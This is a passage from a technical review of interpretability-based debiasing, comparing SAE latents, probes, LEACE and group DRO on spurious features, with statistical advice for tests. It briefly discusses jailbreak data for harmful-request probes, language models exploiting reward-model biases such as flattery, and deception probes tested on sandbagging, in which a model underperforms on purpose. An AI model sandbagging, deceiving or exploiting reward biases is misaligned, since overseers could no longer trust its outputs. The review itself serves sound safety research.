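| 3 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Places within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 5 | Places and attractions, as in travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
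| 7 | Technical terms | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 8 | Laboratory materials and equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The top latent is clearly relevant, so no judge would remove it. But when Kantamneni and colleagues translated "living room" into 15 languages, this latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. This violates the assumption in earlier sections that a core feature predicts the label equally well in every domain. Removing other features can't repair a core feature that fails when the language changes.

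The table also suggests that the judge, o1, is only partly reliable. Kantamneni and colleagues say that o1's ranking roughly follows performance on the French text. This holds for the first seven latents, with a rank correlation of 0.75. But the latent that o1 considered least relevant did best of all on French, and including it reduces the correlation to 0.17. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this latent's description may be wrong or that the French test set has a spurious quality of its own.

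### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results on a more practical task. They trained probes on a chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. The training data combined harmful requests from one collection with ordinary instructions from another. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to make the model comply. Other examples contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as counting the words.

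The 3,850 test examples came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and different harmless requests, such as repeating the text in capitals. This change in data is closer to a natural shift than a planted signal is. A linear probe on the full activations reached an AUC of 0.999 on these examples. Probes on a single SAE latent were much worse. Probes on several latents could almost match the linear probe on familiar data but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

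Part of the problem was that the SAE failed to capture some information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, it lost only 0.002 AUC on familiar test data but 0.048 on the new data. A loss that is barely noticeable in distribution can therefore matter out of distribution (OOD), which is another reason to leave the SAE's error term in place when ablating latents.

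The result is less damaging to interpretable corrections than it looks, because the linear probe's near-perfect score comes from data that Smith and colleagues had already cleaned with the help of an SAE. Early in the project, they inspected the latents that best separated the two training collections. One latent seemed to respond to question marks, and they then noticed that only the harmless collection contained questions. They used such findings to remove formatting differences from the data before training any of the probes in the comparison.

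How much the cleaning helped is unknown, because they don't report how a linear probe does without it. They think they might have found the same problems by other means. Kantamneni and colleagues give an example. An SAE latent that responded to punctuation led them to discover that, in one dataset, AI-written texts were more likely than human ones to end with a full stop. But when they ran the logistic regression probe over a large collection of ordinary text, the tokens that activated it most were also mostly punctuation.

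### Answerable and unanswerable questions

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, used 2,000 examples from SQuAD to find latents that indicate whether a question can be answered, and to train linear probes. Each example pairs a question with a passage that may or may not contain the answer. They then tested on four other sources: a similar set of passages and questions, yes/no questions, equations with a known or unknown variable, and questions about the age of a real celebrity or an invented person.

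On SQuAD, the best single latents were right about 80% of the time and the linear probes about 90%. In the later of the two layers they studied, the results on the other sources varied widely:

- On the equations, several latents and the linear probe all did well.
- On the similar passages, a few latents matched the linear probe.
- On the celebrity questions, the linear probe did badly but some latents did fairly well.
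- On the yes/no questions, the latents did badly.

SAE latents appear to generalise better than linear probes when tested only on celebrities, but appear not to generalise when tested only on yes/no questions. The linear probe's accuracy on the new sources also changed a lot when Heindrich and colleagues trained it on a different sample of SQuAD. Rewording the prompt made little difference to either method.

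For every source, they found a latent that was over 80% accurate when they searched on that source directly, but not when they searched on SQuAD. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent elsewhere. The problem therefore seems to be more the difficulty of choosing latents with data from one domain than a lack of good ones. A human reader might choose better, but the study didn't test this.

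### Is sparse probing the right test?

Marks, who led the work on SHIFT, objected in a discussion of the DeepMind report that sparse probing tests the wrong claim. Sparse probing selects latents by how well they fit the training data, without anyone judging whether they are relevant to the task. Even an SAE that separated every concept perfectly might therefore not produce sparse probes that generalise better. He considers a test fair when people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may use.

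This objection applies to most of the experiments above, since the probes could use any predictive latent. It doesn't apply to the pruning test, in which a language model judged relevance, but that test covered only three tasks. The negative results are therefore good evidence against using SAE latents as a general replacement for linear probes, but much weaker evidence against removing a latent that someone has recognised as spurious.

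Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, criticises recent evaluations on different grounds, arguing that they mostly used clean labels and little distribution shift and so may underestimate the value of SAE probes. That seems only partly fair, because Kantamneni and colleagues also tested with randomly flipped labels, few examples and unbalanced classes. Adding SAE probes to the available methods brought no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions.

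### Reward models and deception probes

Reward models are a harder test of removal. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use those scores to train the language model. The reward model learns from human preferences between pairs of answers, so it can also learn to reward length or flattery. *UNMASK* searched a collection of such preferences for biases without specifying them in advance, and found several known ones. Most were structural, such as an answer's length or its number of list items. Deleting words, which worked well for the biographies, can't remove features like these.

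But length isn't purely spurious, because some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which Bu and colleagues tested two ways of making rewards depend less on length. Both reduced overall accuracy in predicting people's preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. This fits the break-even rule from the bird example.

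*Reward Bias Substitution* mainly argues that correcting one bias can push a language model towards exploiting another, such as flattery or a confident tone. This resembles the Whac-A-Mole problem but is harder to deal with, because training pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model still over-rewards. Even a small remaining bias can therefore have a large effect. The side effects are also hard to predict. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that the correlation between one reward model's scores and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44 after correction, but it reports no significant change in three other cases.

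*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) edits the internals of reward models using SAEs, while *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) intervenes on neurons associated with five types of bias. The second paper used 500 examples from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, both to find the neurons and to decide how many to change. With seven options for each type of bias, that meant choosing among $7^5=16{,}807$ combinations. A search that large can easily find a combination that suits those 500 examples by luck, so measuring the real gain requires new data. The paper also compares its edit with simpler corrections, including a length penalty, which is the right kind of baseline because length can be measured without looking inside the model.

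*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains a new reward model with separate parts for causal and non-causal factors. When a spurious prefix was added to the data, a standard reward model's performance dropped by 11.4 points on familiar data and 5.8 points on new data, while the new model's dropped much less. This supports separating the two kinds of factor during training, but provides little evidence about removing a feature from a finished model.

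Deception probes, which try to detect deception from a model's activations, have a more basic problem. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained them on a model's answers under instructions to deceive. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly anyway. The probes scored these examples the same as real lies, so they were detecting the instruction to deceive rather than successful deception. An experimenter could try to remove the feature that represents the instruction, but in such data it may be impossible to distinguish from deception itself.

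*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) removes features from deception probes without necessarily interpreting them. It splits the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most, and trains a probe on a selected few. The training data are role-play, and the test data cover two versions of an insider-trading scenario and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. An interpretable edit to a deception probe would need to beat this kind of selection, since both discard part of the activations to try to remove the spurious part.

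### Three methods that need no interpretation

An experimenter who already knows the spurious feature has several alternatives to reading a model's internals:

- **Group DRO**, described earlier, minimises the loss of the worst group.
- **Last-layer retraining**, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022, retrains only the network's final layer, on a small set with balanced groups.
- **LEACE** makes the smallest linear change to the activations after which no linear classifier can predict a chosen concept better than by guessing.

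The first two can be very effective when labels are available, as the earlier results on CelebA and Waterbirds showed. Those results aren't directly comparable with those from ablating CLIP's attention heads, because the networks and training differed, but they set a high standard for edits on datasets with group labels.

LEACE is closer to a feature edit, since it changes activations and leaves the weights alone. It works by removing all covariance between the activations and the concept's label. The two-direction example from the section on image models shows what this does. There the activation was $h=c\,u+s\,w$, with $c=\pm1$ for the bird and $s=\pm1$ for the background, and the classifier's score was $c+0.6\,s$. If 95% of the birds have a matching background, the average of $c\,s$ is 0.9, and LEACE turns the score into

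$$c-0.9\,s.$$

The score $c-0.9\,s$ has no covariance with the background, because the average of $(c-0.9\,s)\,s$ is $0.9-0.9=0$. All four combinations of bird and background still get the correct sign, but birds on matching backgrounds now score only 0.1 or −0.1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would reduce accuracy on them to about 84%. If the experimenter instead fits LEACE on data with balanced backgrounds, the score becomes $c$, which is ideal.

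At the other extreme, gender and profession match perfectly, as in the biographies with only male professors and female nurses. The two then have the same labels, so a method that removes all linear information about gender also removes all linear information about profession. If LEACE were fitted on those biographies and applied to them, a linear classifier could not learn profession from the result.

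The table compares what each method needs in order to correct a model.

| Method | Labels for the spurious feature | Target data, or other data that break the spurious link | Human judgement | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | On all training data | Some examples of every group | To name the feature | No |
| Last-layer retraining | On a small extra set | A small balanced set | To name the feature | No |
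| LEACE | On the data used to fit it | Essential if the link is perfect, helpful otherwise | To name the feature | No |
| SAE latents chosen with labels | On the data used to choose them | Essential if the link is perfect, helpful otherwise | To name the feature | Yes |
| SHIFT | None | None | To read every influential latent | Yes |

SHIFT is the only method in the table that needs neither labels for the spurious feature nor data that break the link, but it does need an SAE and a person or language model to judge the SAE's latents. Showing that any of the five methods worked requires labelled target data.

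### When is an interpretable edit the only option?

The simpler methods can still work when a dataset lacks labels, because labels are often easy to get. A language model could probably label gender in thousands of biographies within minutes. The simpler methods fail when the available data contain no examples that separate the spurious feature from the task, and nobody can collect or create any.

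The profession task only partly meets this condition. Within the ambiguous set, gender and profession can't be separated. But an experimenter could fit LEACE on biographies from other professions that include both men and women, then apply it to professors and nurses. This works only if gender has a similar direction in both sets of activations. That is easy to check for gender, but it might not be true of another feature. The experimenter could also delete the gendered words, so an edit guided by SAE latents was one option among several.

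Marks accepts that the success of word deletion makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on harder tasks. He still thinks interpretability is mainly valuable in cases where data can't isolate the unwanted behaviour. His example is a language model that might say either what it believes is correct or what it thinks the human believes is correct. Both rules may produce the same output whenever the human can check the answer, so ordinary labels don't distinguish them. If someone could find separate latents for the two rules, they could remove one rule and keep the other, which group DRO and LEACE can't do.

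Another participant in the discussion doubted that this problem would arise often in practice. Interpretability also takes a lot of work, and someone who put the same effort into creating data might be able to separate the two rules. Whether that would work probably depends on the feature. People can write biographies of female professors, but it is harder to create examples on which a model's beliefs differ from a human's when nobody knows what the model believes.

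Natural shifts often fall between these cases. In the tumour dataset, every image has a label for its hospital but none for its stain. Group DRO can use the hospitals as groups, which encourages the model to do well on every training hospital, but it can't directly target a stain that occurs only at a new hospital. An edit could remove a latent that responds to stain in general, if the SAE has learned one. But the answerability results suggest that a latent found on one source of data may not be the right one on another.

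A direct comparison of all these methods on the same natural shift is hard to find.

### What a credible test needs

**Random edits of equal size.** The experimenter should also remove the same number of features at random, choosing from those that are active and affect the classifier, and compare the results with those of the chosen edit. Random explanations can similarly test whether training on approved ones works for the stated reason. One random edit isn't enough. With 19, a chosen edit that was no better than random would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all.

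Every method should get the same validation data and a similar number of attempts, and nobody should use the test domain to choose settings. If each of 100 useless settings has an independent random error of one point, the best will look about 2.5 points better than it is.

The competing methods also need to be designed with the same care. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes using every token beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of 60 datasets. When they added a baseline that could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the finished paper's conclusions as substantially more negative than those of an earlier post about the work.

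Results from one held-out domain can be badly misleading, as the answerability study showed, so the experimenter should test on several and report each one separately. Thousands of examples from one hospital give a precise estimate for that hospital but little information about others.

Removing a useful spurious feature should lower in-distribution (ID) accuracy somewhat, so experimenters should report the change in ID accuracy alongside the OOD gain. If both improve, that suggests a different cause, such as less overfitting. As with VQA-CP, both numbers should come from the same edited model.

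**Enough test examples.** With accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent examples, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 80% accuracy on 300 examples, the size of the shifted sets of Kantamneni and colleagues, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{300}}\approx 0.023,$$

or 2.3 percentage points. Suppose an edit raises accuracy from 80% to 84%. If the original and edited models were tested on different sets of 300 examples, the difference of four points would have a standard error of 3.1 points and could easily be chance.

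Testing both models on the same examples can narrow this, because the examples that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Let $b$ be the number of examples that only the edited model gets right and $c$ the number that only the original gets right. The gain is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

A gain of four points means that $b-c=12$. The precision depends on how many predictions the edit changes:

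| Corrected by the edit ($b$) | Broken by the edit ($c$) | Gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9 | 4 points | 1.8 points |
| 51 | 39 | 4 points | 3.2 points |

In the first row, the gain is more than twice its standard error, which is moderate evidence of a real improvement. In the second row, the edit changes so many predictions that pairing gives no advantage. An edit that removes one narrow feature should give results more like the first row. Neither standard error includes variation between training runs, so the experimenter should also repeat the edit on several separately trained classifiers.
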